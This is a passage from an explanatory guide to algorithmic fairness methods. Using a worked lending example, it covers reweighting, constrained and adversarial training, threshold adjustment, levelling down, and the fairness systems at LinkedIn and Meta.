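If the lender knew every applicant's outcome, 80% of its records would come from group A, 76% would show repayment and 64% would show both. A repaid loan in group A would therefore get a weight of 0.8 × 0.76 / 0.64, or 0.95. The numerator is the share of records that would be repaid loans in group A if both groups repaid at the same rate, and the denominator is the actual share.

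| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 640 | 0.95 | 608 |
| A, defaulted | 160 | 1.20 | 192 |
| B, repaid | 120 | 1.27 | 152 |
| B, defaulted | 80 | 0.60 | 48 |

Both groups now have a weighted repayment rate of 76%, although no new information has entered the data.

Reweighting is easy to try, because it needs only the group membership of past borrowers and software that accepts weights. However, it can leave the gap in decisions unchanged. Suppose that a simple model uses only income, and that 90% of high earners and 40% of low earners repay in both groups. High earners make up 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so the groups' repayment rates are 80% and 60%. After reweighting, the model estimates repayment rates of 89% for high earners and 43% for low earners. With a cut-off of 80%, it still approves only high earners, who are 80% of group A and 40% of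 group B. The gap remains because the weights made the groups' repayment rates equal but not their incomes. The weights also made the scores slightly wrong, since 40% of low earners repay, not 43%.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) tested the reweighting formula on four datasets. Other methods rarely beat it on both accuracy and disparity at once, but it often left a substantial disparity.

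A firm can also search for weights instead of calculating them. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the most successful candidates. For the lender, each candidate would be a set of four weights between 0 and 2, one for each row of the table. The researchers tested 20 candidates in each of 50 rounds by training a model with each set of weights and measuring its predictive performance and disparity.

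On 11 datasets, the formula's weights were not significantly better than equal weights. The evolved weights produced better compromises than either on ten datasets when the goals were accuracy and statistical parity, but on only two when the goals were accuracy and similar false negative rates. When AUC replaced accuracy, they did so on seven datasets with statistical parity and five with similar false negative rates. The researchers judged each method by the best of its roughly 1,000 models on the test data. A firm has to choose one model before it knows how well it will do on new applicants, so it should expect smaller gains.

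Saini and colleagues also explain why statistical parity may have been easier to improve. In their invented example, a model approves nobody in a group of two and three people in a group of four. After reweighting, it approves only one person in the larger group and still nobody in the smaller one. The gap in selection rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25. Accuracy stays the same because, of the two people now refused, one had been wrongly approved and the other deserved approval. This is an example of *levelling down*, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting anyone.

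### Training under a constraint

A fairness constraint limits the gap in the model's decisions directly. For statistical parity, the software solves this problem:

minimise error(*h*)

subject to |rate*ₐ*(*h*) − rate(*h*)| ≤ *ε* for every group *a*

Here *h* is a classifier, rate*ₐ* is a group's selection rate, rate is the overall selection rate, and *ε* is the largest gap the firm will accept. The lender approves 69% of all applicants, so group A is 6 percentage points above the overall rate and group B is 24 points below it. Both gaps would exceed a limit of 5 points.

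The 80 percent rule needs a different constraint because it concerns a ratio. If group A has the higher selection rate, the constraint is

0.8 × rate_A(*h*) − rate_B(*h*) ≤ 0

For the lender, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.45, or 0.15, so it violates the constraint.

Most training software cannot handle such constraints. Agarwal and colleagues' *reductions* method turns the problem into a series of ordinary training runs. It first moves the constraints into the objective, which gives an expression called the Lagrangian:

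*L*(*h*, *λ*) = error(*h*) + Σ*ₖ* *λₖ* × (violation*ₖ*(*h*) − *ε*)

Each group contributes two violations, one for a selection rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. The multiplier *λₖ* is a price, never negative, that the model pays for each unit of violation *k*. The difficulty is finding the right prices. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, describe the procedure as a game between a learner, which trains classifiers, and an auditor, which sets the prices:

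1. The auditor starts with the same price for every constraint.
2. The learner converts the prices into a cost for approving or refusing each person in the training data, and trains a classifier that minimises the total cost.
3. The auditor measures the new classifier's violations and raises the prices of the constraints it violates most.
4. The two repeat these steps and average the classifiers. They stop when neither side could do noticeably better by changing its choice.

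With two groups and statistical parity, the learner adds a charge for every approval in one group and a bonus for every approval in the other, and the two balance across the training data. The lender's group A is four times as large as group B, so a charge of 25 in group A would go with a bonus of 100 in group B. A loan with repayment chance *p* has an expected profit of 500*p* − 400, so if the model takes each applicant's group as an input, it approves people in group A whose repayment chance is above 85% and people in group B whose chance is above 60%.

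The method also works if the firm uses group membership only for training and not as a model input. The model then applies the charge and the bonus through whatever variables correlate with membership. If half of the applicants from a postcode are in group B, the average bonus there is 37.50 and the cut-off for everyone there falls to 72.5%. Group A applicants there benefit too, while group B applicants in mostly group A areas may face a higher cut-off than before. A constraint can thus equalise the group rates by favouring people who resemble typical members of the disadvantaged group.

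The result is a set of trained classifiers rather than a single model. To decide on an applicant, the software picks one at random, so someone whom 70% of them would approve has a 70% chance of a loan. Agarwal and colleagues randomise because it allows better compromises between accuracy and fairness, but a lender may struggle to explain a random decision to a refused applicant. According to *FIFA* (2022), a paper on making fairness carry over to new data, storing every intermediate classifier also becomes impractical with large models.

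The alternative is to try a range of penalties and keep the single classifier with the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. With two groups, statistical parity requires searching over one number. With four groups, it requires searching over three, and equalized odds requires six. Agarwal and colleagues say searches of this size take too much computation.

This method does not suit fairness measures such as calibration and equal precision, because they depend on who receives a given score or decision, and the method needs groups that stay the same whatever the model decides. Its guarantees are also weaker for small groups. In most cases, the possible error in a group's selection rate shrinks with the square root of the number of its records. The lender's margin of error is therefore about twice as wide for group B as for group A, and the lender should check group B's rate on applicants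 it did not use in training. Even then, a constraint that holds across all applicants may fail among the few with the highest scores, as it did in the tax audit experiments.

Recent work extends the method to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as approving, refusing or referring an application to a loan officer. Boubekraoui and colleagues' version can also enforce several fairness measures at once. On seven datasets with several outcomes and three with two, they report fairness improvements of up to 92%. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) also trains a classifier for several outcomes, by solving a series of cost-sensitive problems. Neither extension removes the arithmetic conflicts between fairness measures. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become meaningless if a firm demands measures that contradict each other.

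### Penalties and adversaries

Instead of setting a limit, a firm can add a penalty for unfairness to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + *λ* × (group gap)²

The formula resembles the Lagrangian, but the analyst fixes *λ* in advance. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a constraint guarantees that the model stays within the limit, while a penalty usually gives a smooth loss that standard gradient-based software can minimise. This makes penalties convenient for neural networks. But *λ* has no natural business meaning, so the analyst has to train models with several values and measure the gap each one leaves.

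Penalizing differences in average scores can also leave a gap in approval rates. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.82, while half of group B scores 0.94 and the other half 0.70. Both averages are 0.82, but a cut-off of 0.80 approves all of group A and only half of group B.

*Adversarial training* adds a second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict an applicant's group from the main model's prediction. The main model's loss increases when the adversary succeeds. If the adversary receives only the prediction, training pushes the main model towards statistical parity, because predictions reveal nothing about group membership when their distribution is the same in both groups. If the adversary also receives the true outcome, training pushes the main model towards equalized odds, because the distribution must then be the same in both groups among good payers and among defaulters.

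The adversary can detect differences that a penalty on averages overlooks, including the one in the example above. However, its failure proves little if the adversary is weak or undertrained. The lender should still calculate the gaps itself on new data.

### Separate models and the worst-off group

None of these methods necessarily recovers the 20 good prospects among group B's late payers. If the lender counted each record in group B four times, the estimated repayment rate for all late payers would rise from 66% to 75%, still below the cut-off. With enough extra weight on group B, the model would approve all late payers, including the 80 in group A, on whom the lender would lose 8,000. The lender needs a model that can estimate a separate repayment rate for late payers in each group.

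The lender could train a separate model for each group, or a single model in which group membership can change the effect of other variables. Separate models suit large groups with clearly different patterns. They fail when one group is small, and they gave disappointing results in experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Blattner and Nelson. Agarwal and colleagues mention a compromise called transfer learning, in which separate models still learn from each other's data. For example, the lender could keep group A's estimates of how income and debts affect repayment and use group B's records only to correct the effect of late payments.

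To use group-specific models, the lender also needs to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. It can sometimes avoid this by finding the reason for the difference between groups. If late payments mean less for people with irregular wages, the lender can record how applicants are paid and let the model combine that with their late payments. This would also help people in group A with irregular wages, whom a group-specific model would still misjudge.

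Another approach keeps one model but changes whose errors count. *Worst-group training* minimises

max(loss in group A, loss in group B)

Suppose group A makes up 80% of the data. One model has error rates of 10% in group A and 30% in group B, and another has rates of 16% and 20%. Ordinary training selects the first because its average error is lower (14% against 16.8%), while worst-group training selects the second because its highest group error is lower. Unlike a constraint that requires equal error rates, worst-group training doesn't reward a higher error rate in group A unless the rate in group B falls.

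Worst-group training can greatly increase one group's error for little benefit to the other. If group B's records are so uninformative that no model can get its error below 29%, worst-group training would lower that error from 30% to 29% even if group A's error rose sharply. It is therefore a poor choice when the problem is a missing variable.

Some versions do not require data on who belongs to which group. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a method that minimises the worst loss over every population reasonably similar to the training data, which protects any sufficiently large group that the model might serve badly. Its developers retrain the model repeatedly, because people whom a service treats badly may leave and make up a smaller share of the next dataset. But the method may also focus on people whose outcomes are unpredictable, because it cannot distinguish them from a neglected group.

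### Searching among equally accurate models

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still make different decisions about many people. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a firm may therefore be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, but is unlikely to do so if it selects models only by accuracy. A *less discriminatory alternative* is a model that serves the business purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

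The simplest way to look for one is to retrain. Training often involves random choices, such as which records to use or the order in which to process them, so each run can give a different model. The firm discards models that are not accurate enough and keeps the one with the smallest gap among the rest. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, address the problem of when to stop. With *c* for the cost of training another model and *b* for the value of reducing the disparity by one unit, the firm can stop when

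expected reduction from one more model ≤ *c*/*b*

If another run costs the lender 200 and it values each percentage point off the gap at 10,000, it should stop when it expects another run to reduce the gap by no more than 0.02 points. The lender doesn't know the expected reduction, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. The limit holds with high probability even though the lender decides as it goes along whether to continue. In their tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes to very little after fewer than ten.

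Such a search can show only that more random retraining would be a waste. It does not test models with other variables or a different structure. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different families of models as well as variants within one family, and uses mortgage lending as its example.

A deliberate search can find more. The firm can reverse the constrained problem, so that accuracy becomes the limit and the gap becomes the objective:

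minimise gap(*h*)

subject to error(*h*) ≤ lowest error + tolerance

This can work well because decisions near the cut-off barely affect the business's profit. The lender expects to lose only 10 on an applicant with a 78% chance of repaying. Approving ten such people in group B would cost it 100, about 0.24% of its 41,500 profit, and raise the group's selection rate by 5 percentage points.

In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) compared a deliberate search among sufficiently accurate models with picking any one of them. The fairest model was much fairer than a randomly chosen one. The number of acceptable models also grew very quickly as the allowed loss of accuracy increased, so they advise firms to allow the largest loss the business can bear. But a firm should expect to lose all the accuracy it allows, because in large datasets the average acceptable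 model loses the full amount. "Equally accurate" models may therefore all be slightly less accurate than the best one.

These results describe an ideal search. Dai and colleagues count every possible combination of approvals and refusals as a model, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models for the lender's 1,000 applicants. They acknowledge that ordinary training might never find some of them. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) also cautions that having many good models may not bring the promised benefits in practice.

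A search can also select a model whose gap looks small partly by chance. If group B's true selection rate is 45% and the lender measures it on 200 people, the estimate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the model with the smallest measured gap has probably benefited from chance. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that formal definitions of a less discriminatory model run into fundamental problems without held-out data, meaning records that played no part in building either model. Someone who already knows who repaid can easily write a rule that looks accurate and fair on those people but fails on the next applicants. The lender should therefore set aside some records before the search and use them only once, to compare the selected model with its current one.

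### Fairness instructions in plain language

Some recent software lets an analyst ask for a fairer model in words. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) used a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to build decision trees, which predict an outcome through a series of simple questions about each case. GPT-5 could examine the data, train small trees, cut off and replace branches, and test the result. Each tree took at most ten minutes to build and cost no more than $0.30. The finished tree runs without the language model, and people can read its rules.

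The researchers built a tree that corrected for gender bias in census data on income. The gaps in selection rates and true positive rates were considerably smaller than in a tree built without this correction. AUC was somewhat lower, but still higher than that of a standard decision tree.

An instruction is much weaker than a constraint because it sets no numerical limit and guarantees nothing about the result. Yakushev and colleagues call their test a coarse initial exploration. The census dataset is also among the most common in fairness research, so GPT-5 may have learned about the dataset's gender bias from published papers, which would not cover a lender's private files.

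Unlike weights and constraints, this method can bring in knowledge from outside the data. In another experiment, the researchers removed blood glucose from the training data for a diabetes model and told GPT-5 only that the variable would be available later. The resulting tree used glucose about as well as one trained with it. The lender might similarly be able to use rent payments before it has records linking them to loan repayment. But the link between late rent and loan repayment in group B is not well known, unlike the link between glucose and diabetes. A language model could fill that gap with a stereotype, and Yakushev and colleagues found that misleading descriptions of a dataset could make the trees worse. The lender should treat any rule the model suggests about rent as a guess until it has repayment records to check it against.

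### What modelling cannot remove

The data limits what all these methods can achieve. Wang and colleagues describe this limit as a frontier, which is the highest accuracy any model could reach under a given cap on disparity, even with unlimited records and computing power. They call the discrimination that this frontier reflects *aleatoric* because it comes from the data. If a firm's model is less accurate than the frontier allows at the same disparity, the shortfall is *epistemic*, and better modelling could remove it.

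The limit is most severe when the lender's variables don't help predict who in group B will repay. Any model must then approve good payers and defaulters in that group at the same rate. Equalized odds would require the same in group A, so the lender could not use what it knows about who will repay there. Since 80% of group A would repay, loans made this way would only break even. The lender would lose its entire profit of 40,000 from group A and would be no better at identifying good payers in group B.

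Nobody can test every possible model, so Wang and colleagues estimate the frontier from above. Their program calculates the best conceivable combination of error rates, checks whether the available variables could produce it, and adds a restriction if they could not. Repeating these steps gives an increasingly tight upper limit on accuracy, and any trained model gives a lower limit.

On the standard census and COMPAS datasets, the reductions method and a leading post-processing method came near the limit when they started from a nearly optimal model. Wang and colleagues conclude that developing more algorithms for such datasets brings diminishing returns. However, they trained and tested on the same data to remove sampling error, so their result does not show that a lender with 200 records from group B would get as close.

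They then deleted each value for women in the census data, and for Black defendants in the COMPAS data, with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70%, and kept the probability at 10% for everyone else. They filled each gap with the variable's most common value. As more values went missing, the frontier fell, and the reductions method could keep the disparity low only by giving up more accuracy.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether a particular model is already at the limit. The test is designed for data in which some outcomes are missing because of earlier decisions, as they are for the lender's refused applicants. A model counts as a less discriminatory alternative only if it is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair as the current one, and strictly better on one of these. The test assumes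 that no such model exists and measures the evidence against that assumption. With few records from group B, it may not detect a better model even if one exists, so a firm could not use a small sample to prove that its disparity is unavoidable.

The frontier also depends on which variables the firm has, so new information such as rent histories can move it. If several well-tuned methods all lose about the same accuracy for the same reduction in the gap, the lender would probably do better to pay for rent checks than to try another algorithm.

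## Adjusting the model's output

A lender that cannot retrain its model, perhaps because it bought the model from a vendor, can still change what it does with the scores. The simplest change is to give each group its own threshold, which requires only past scores, outcomes and group membership. But post-processing adds no information about any applicant, so it cannot improve how well the model separates good payers from defaulters within a group.

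Suppose the lender lowers group B's threshold until it approves 50 more applicants, of whom 30 repay and 20 default.

| | Group B before | Group B after | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 45% | 70% | 75% |
| True positive rate | 62.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| False positive rate | 18.75% | 43.75% | 25% |
| Share of approved loans repaid | 83.3% | 75% | 93.3% |

The true positive rates now match, and the ratio of selection rates rises to 0.93, which passes the 80 percent rule. However, applicants who would default are much more likely to get a loan in group B than in group A, and the gap between the groups in the share of loans repaid has grown from 10 points to 18.

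The new loans also lose money, because only 60% of the 50 new borrowers repay and the lender needs 80% to break even. It loses an average of 100 on each new borrower, or 5,000 in total, which is about 12% of its original profit of 41,500.

### Equalizing both error rates

Lowering one threshold equalized the true positive rates but not the false positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, show how to equalize both without touching the model. Their method replaces some of the model's decisions with lotteries. For each group, let *p* be the chance of approving someone the model approved, and *q* the chance of approving someone it refused. Then

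new true positive rate = *p* × old true positive rate + *q* × (1 − old true positive rate)

new false positive rate = *p* × old false positive rate + *q* × (1 − old false positive rate)

With two groups there are four probabilities to choose. The lender wants the most profitable combination that gives both groups the same two rates. Profit and both rates are linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves almost instantly. The lender has 760 good payers and 240 would-be defaulters in total, so once the rates match,

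profit = 76,000 × true positive rate − 96,000 × false positive rate

The best solution leaves group B's decisions unchanged, so nobody in that group gains anything. In group A, the lender randomly approves 71.25% of the applicants the model approved and 1.25% of those it refused. Group A's true positive rate falls to 62.5% and its false positive rate to 18.75%, the same as group B's. The lender approves 160 fewer good payers in group A, which costs it 16,000, and 10 fewer defaulters, which saves it 4,000, so its profit falls by 12,000.

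A lender that has the scores as well as the decisions can often do better. For each group, it can plot a curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot. If the curves cross at a useful point, one fixed threshold per group is enough. Otherwise the lender picks a point on or below both curves and reaches it in at least one group by randomizing between two thresholds. In that group, it approves everyone above the higher threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and draws lots for those in between. If the lender only needs equal true positive rates and the scores are fine-grained, it can move each group's threshold until the rates match, without a lottery.

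Since the common point cannot lie above either curve, the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict limits how accurately the lender can classify everyone. Hardt and colleagues measured the lost profit using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. They compared each rule with the most profitable set of separate thresholds for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers.

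| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than their white or Asian counterparts. Statistical parity reversed this. Equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group. The percentages are illustrative, because a default on any of a person's accounts counted as a default. Among people with a score of 620, a common cut-off, about 18% defaulted by that definition, but only about 2% would default on a given new loan.

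Hardt and colleagues also prove that correcting a model after training loses little if its scores are already close to the best possible. With losses scaled from 0 to 1, the corrected decisions lose at most 2√2 × *d* more than the best decisions that satisfy equalized odds. Here *d* is the largest gap, at any threshold, between the shares of people that the actual and ideal scores place above it, measured separately for good payers and defaulters in each group. The guarantee is only relative to other decisions that satisfy equalized odds, which may all be poor. It also requires the ideal scores to take group membership into account.

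Hardt and colleagues also show a limit of post-processing. They construct two situations with identical statistics for groups, scores and outcomes. In one, the score uses a marker of group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would object more to the first score than to the second, but a method that uses only groups, scores and outcomes must correct both in the same way. They therefore recommend post-processing only when a firm can no longer invest in better variables and more data.

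### Changing decisions near the cut-off

*Reject-option classification* changes decisions only for people about whom the model is least certain. The firm defines a band around its cut-off, within which it gives the favourable decision to members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to everyone else. It decides all other cases as usual. The name comes from classifiers that can decline to decide a difficult case. Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang proposed the fairness version in 2012.

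With a band from 0.75 to 0.85, the lender would approve everyone in group B who scores at least 0.75 and require at least 0.85 from group A. The cost per person is small: approving an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying loses the lender 25 on average, and refusing one with an 85% chance forgoes 25. In effect, the method sets two group thresholds at equal distances from the original one. The lender chooses only the width of the band, so widening it to help group B also makes loans harder to get in group A. The lender could instead check the rent history of applicants in the band, which would give it better grounds for approving or refusing them.

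### Recalibration

Unlike group thresholds, *recalibration* changes the scores themselves so that they match observed outcomes in each group. In the earlier example of late payers, the model gave everyone a 66% chance of repaying, although the true rates were 60% in group A and 90% in group B. If no other applicants have that score, the lender can replace it with each group's true rate. The lender would then approve the late payers in group B without retraining the model.

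With few records, a separate correction for every score would mostly follow chance. *Platt scaling* estimates just two numbers for each group, *a* and *b*, and converts an old score *s* into

new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bs*))

This can correct scores that are generally too low or too extreme in one group, but not a problem confined to late payers, because it adjusts the whole range of scores with one smooth curve. It also keeps the order of people within each group, as long as *b* is positive.

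De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Platt scaling as a way to bring a model closer to equalized odds. On its own, however, it makes the scores better calibrated. When base rates differ, calibrated scores generally violate equalized odds, so recalibrating can widen the gap in error rates. It also doesn't help a lender whose scores are already accurate in both groups but less informative in group B. Recalibration is mainly useful for correcting errors in the scores, which can raise profit and help the group that the model underrates.

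### Levelling down

The lottery solution closed both gaps by refusing 160 more good payers in group A. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that standard fairness methods often close gaps this way, at least in part because they measure success by the gap between groups. A method that lowers the better-off group's rate scores the same as one that raises the other group's.

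Requiring the best overall accuracy or profit makes the problem worse. In either group, reclassifying people near the cut-off reduces accuracy or profit the least, so the best solution usually moves both groups towards each other. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the lender's approved applicants score either 0.95 or 0.80. In group A, about 67 score 0.80, of whom about 53 would repay. The lender expects to break even on these 67, so refusing them costs it nothing and lowers group A's true positive rate from 87.5% to about 79%. To match that rate, group B needs only 20 more good payers instead of 30, which the lender can get by making about 33 new loans, at a loss of about 3,300 instead of 5,000. This is the cheapest way to equalize the true positive rates, but refusing the 53 good payers in group A helps nobody in group B, and ten good payers in group B lose the loans they would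 have got under the earlier plan.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found levelling down in two popular software toolkits. They ran Fairlearn's introductory code, which used the reductions method, on census income data. They enforced equal selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn, and each time the software raised the worse-off group's rate and lowered the better-off group's. Reweighting with IBM's AI Fairness 360 did the same for women and men in the German Credit data. Levelling down therefore affects training methods as well as post-processing. It is easy to miss because standard reports give only the difference between two groups' rates, so a firm should report each group's rate before and after the correction.

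The main example is an imagined system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Hospitals could narrow the gap by lowering the risk threshold for testing Black patients, but at some point they would be calling in too many healthy people. If a gap remained, they could close it only by missing more cancers among white patients, which would be hard to defend.

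If the lender can fund only 690 loans, however, each additional loan to group B requires refusing one to group A, so group A's losses make group B's gains possible. This is redistribution, whereas Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize losses that benefit no one. Someone might also defend levelling down by arguing that equality matters in itself, or that unequal treatment stigmatizes the group that gets less. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that such justifications rarely apply in practice, partly because developers do not collect the evidence needed to support them. They add that levelling down can itself stigmatize people and weaken solidarity between groups.

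Another defence is Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives. Under equalized odds, a lender that predicts badly for group B also loses profit on group A, so it has a strong reason to collect better data. In the running example, the rent checks raised group B's true positive rate to 89.2% and added 900 to profit, while the lottery cost 12,000. The incentive is real, but the 160 good payers in group A go without loans until the lender's predictions improve. The incentive also fails if the lender finds it cheaper to leave a market than to improve its predictions there.

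Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate for every group. If the lender requires a true positive rate of at least 80%, it has to approve 21 more good payers in group B. It can do this by making 35 new loans, at a loss of 3,500, without refusing anyone in group A. This costs about 200 more than the cheapest way to equalize the rates, but the 53 good payers in group A keep their loans. The two groups' rates still differ by 7.5 points, and someone still has to justify the choice of 80%.

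### Are equal error rates the right goal?

A minimum rate avoids levelling down but can still require the lender to approve people it expects to lose money on. A broader objection applies to any use of thresholds to equalize rates. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues argue for a consequentialist approach, which judges an algorithm by its effects on people instead of by whether its rates match. Their co-author Sharad Goel has long criticized equal error rates.

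Their example is screening for lung cancer. A scan can catch cancer early, but it can also lead to false alarms and invasive biopsies. They treat a 2% risk as the point where the expected benefits and harms balance. They applied a standard risk model to participants in a national screening trial and calculated the thresholds that would equalize either the share of people recommended for screening or the share of people with cancer whom screening would miss.

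| | Recommended at 2% | Cancer patients missed at 2% | Threshold for equal screening rates | Threshold for equal shares missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Equalizing screening rates would mean denying a scan to Black patients with a 2.5% risk, who are expected to benefit, and recommending one to Hispanic and Asian patients with a 1.3% risk, who are expected to be worse off. Equalizing the share of missed cancers causes the same kind of harm. The rates differ at a common threshold mainly because the groups' risks are distributed differently. Hispanic patients who develop cancer are more likely to have had low estimated risks beforehand, so a common threshold misses a larger share of them even though it treats patients with the same risk alike.

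The argument depends on accurate risk estimates. If the model underestimates Hispanic patients' risks, some patients it places below the 2% threshold belong above it, and recalibration is the right response. Coots and colleagues are also concerned about biased target variables in health algorithms. A high rate of missed cases can also be a reason to look for better predictors, even if it is a bad reason to move the threshold.

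The objection also applies less directly to the lender. The 2% threshold is meant to serve the patient, who experiences both the benefits and the harms of a scan, whereas the 80% threshold reflects only the lender's profit. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying might benefit from a loan for a car they need for work, although borrowers who default would end up with a damaged credit record. To judge the lower threshold by its consequences, the lender would have to find out what happened to the 50 new borrowers. If the 30 who repaid gained a lot and the 20 who defaulted suffered little, the loans could be worth their cost of 5,000 to society. A smaller loan or one with gentler terms might achieve the same benefit with less harm.

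### Re-ranking candidates at LinkedIn

Thresholds work for approvals and refusals, but a recruiter's search returns a ranked list, and candidates far down the list may never be seen. A group gains little from a fair share of the whole list if its members all appear on the tenth page. *Re-ranking* changes the order so that each part of the list meets a target.

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, adopted this approach for its recruiter search. Its engineers Sahin Cem Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Krishnaram Kenthapadi described the system in 2019. For each search, the target is the gender mix of the candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria. If 40% of them are women, the top five should include at least two women and the top ten at least four. A simple version of the algorithm fills the list from the top:

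1. It checks whether leaving a group out of the next position would put that group below its minimum.
2. If so, it places that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate there.
3. Otherwise, it places the highest-scoring candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

Candidates of the same gender stay in their original order. In an online experiment, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no significant change in LinkedIn's business metrics. The company then extended the system to all users of its recruiter product.

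The result shows that a large firm can re-rank people at scale without an obvious commercial cost. The engineers measured the lists and recruiters' activity on the site, so the result does not show whether more women were hired. The target also inherits any bias in the search criteria. If a recruiter requires ten years of uninterrupted experience and this excludes many women, the re-ranked list will accurately reflect a pool that is already missing those women.

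### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta corrects how it delivers housing ads under a legal settlement. According to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged in June 2022 that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who saw housing ads. Meta agreed to pay the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, stop using one of its targeting tools for housing, and build a Variance Reduction System.

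The system compares an advertisement's actual audience with its eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any advertisement on Meta. For each demographic group, it calculates the share of the advertisement's impressions (the times it appeared on a screen) and the share of all advertising impressions that the group's members in the eligible audience received over the past 30 days. Then

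variance = ½ × Σ |actual share − eligible share|

where the sum runs over the groups. If men make up 50% of the eligible impressions but receive 60% of the advertisement's, the variance is 10%, meaning that a tenth of the impressions would have to move from men to women. Users report their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how Meta reduces the variance. Advertisements compete in an auction for each chance to appear, and their value is

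total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The system does not change this prediction, but multiplies the bid by a factor that makes the advertisement more or less likely to win. A separate model determines whether to raise or lower the bid, using the latest measured variance and a numerical summary of the user that does not explicitly include race or gender.

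The settlement sets targets for the share of housing advertisements whose variance stays within 5% or 10%. The outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, verified that Meta exceeded every target. The table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions and uses figures from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024) and its October 2024 follow-up.

| Variance within | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
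|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Even with Meta in compliance, about one advertisement in seven had a racial variance above 10% in the later period. Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, but its verification was limited because it recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a race. It also reported that a fault in late 2023 left some samples of the eligible audience too small, but concluded that this did not change the verdict.

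Imana and colleagues object to the measure itself. It counts impressions instead of people, so Meta could improve its results by showing the same women an advertisement repeatedly. It gives an advertisement with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets by concentrating on small advertisers. It also permits levelling down. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and an advertisement has 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, removing 200 of the men's impressions reduces the variance to zero without reaching any more women.

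The researchers then ran pairs of identical real advertisements, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced variance, but it reached fewer people for the same budget, so advertisers paid more per person. The researchers also tried dividing an advertisement's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. The extra cost therefore came from how Meta chose to comply, and balanced delivery did not require it.

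Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements. The Justice Department announced that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026. That date has passed, so unless the court extended the settlement, Meta no longer has to meet its targets, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no compliance report for any period after August 2024, so the published figures do not show whether the improvement lasted until oversight was due to end.

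### When staff make the final decision

Meta's auction acts on the adjusted bids automatically, but a loan officer or recruiter can override a recommendation, which can undo a correction. Suppose the lender has lowered group B's threshold, so the model recommends approving 600 people in group A and 140 in group B. Loan officers reject 5% of the recommended applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B, regardless of whether they would repay. The true positive rates drop from 87.5% in both groups to 83% in group A and 70% in group B. The ratio of selection rates drops from 0.93 to 0.79, just below four-fifths.

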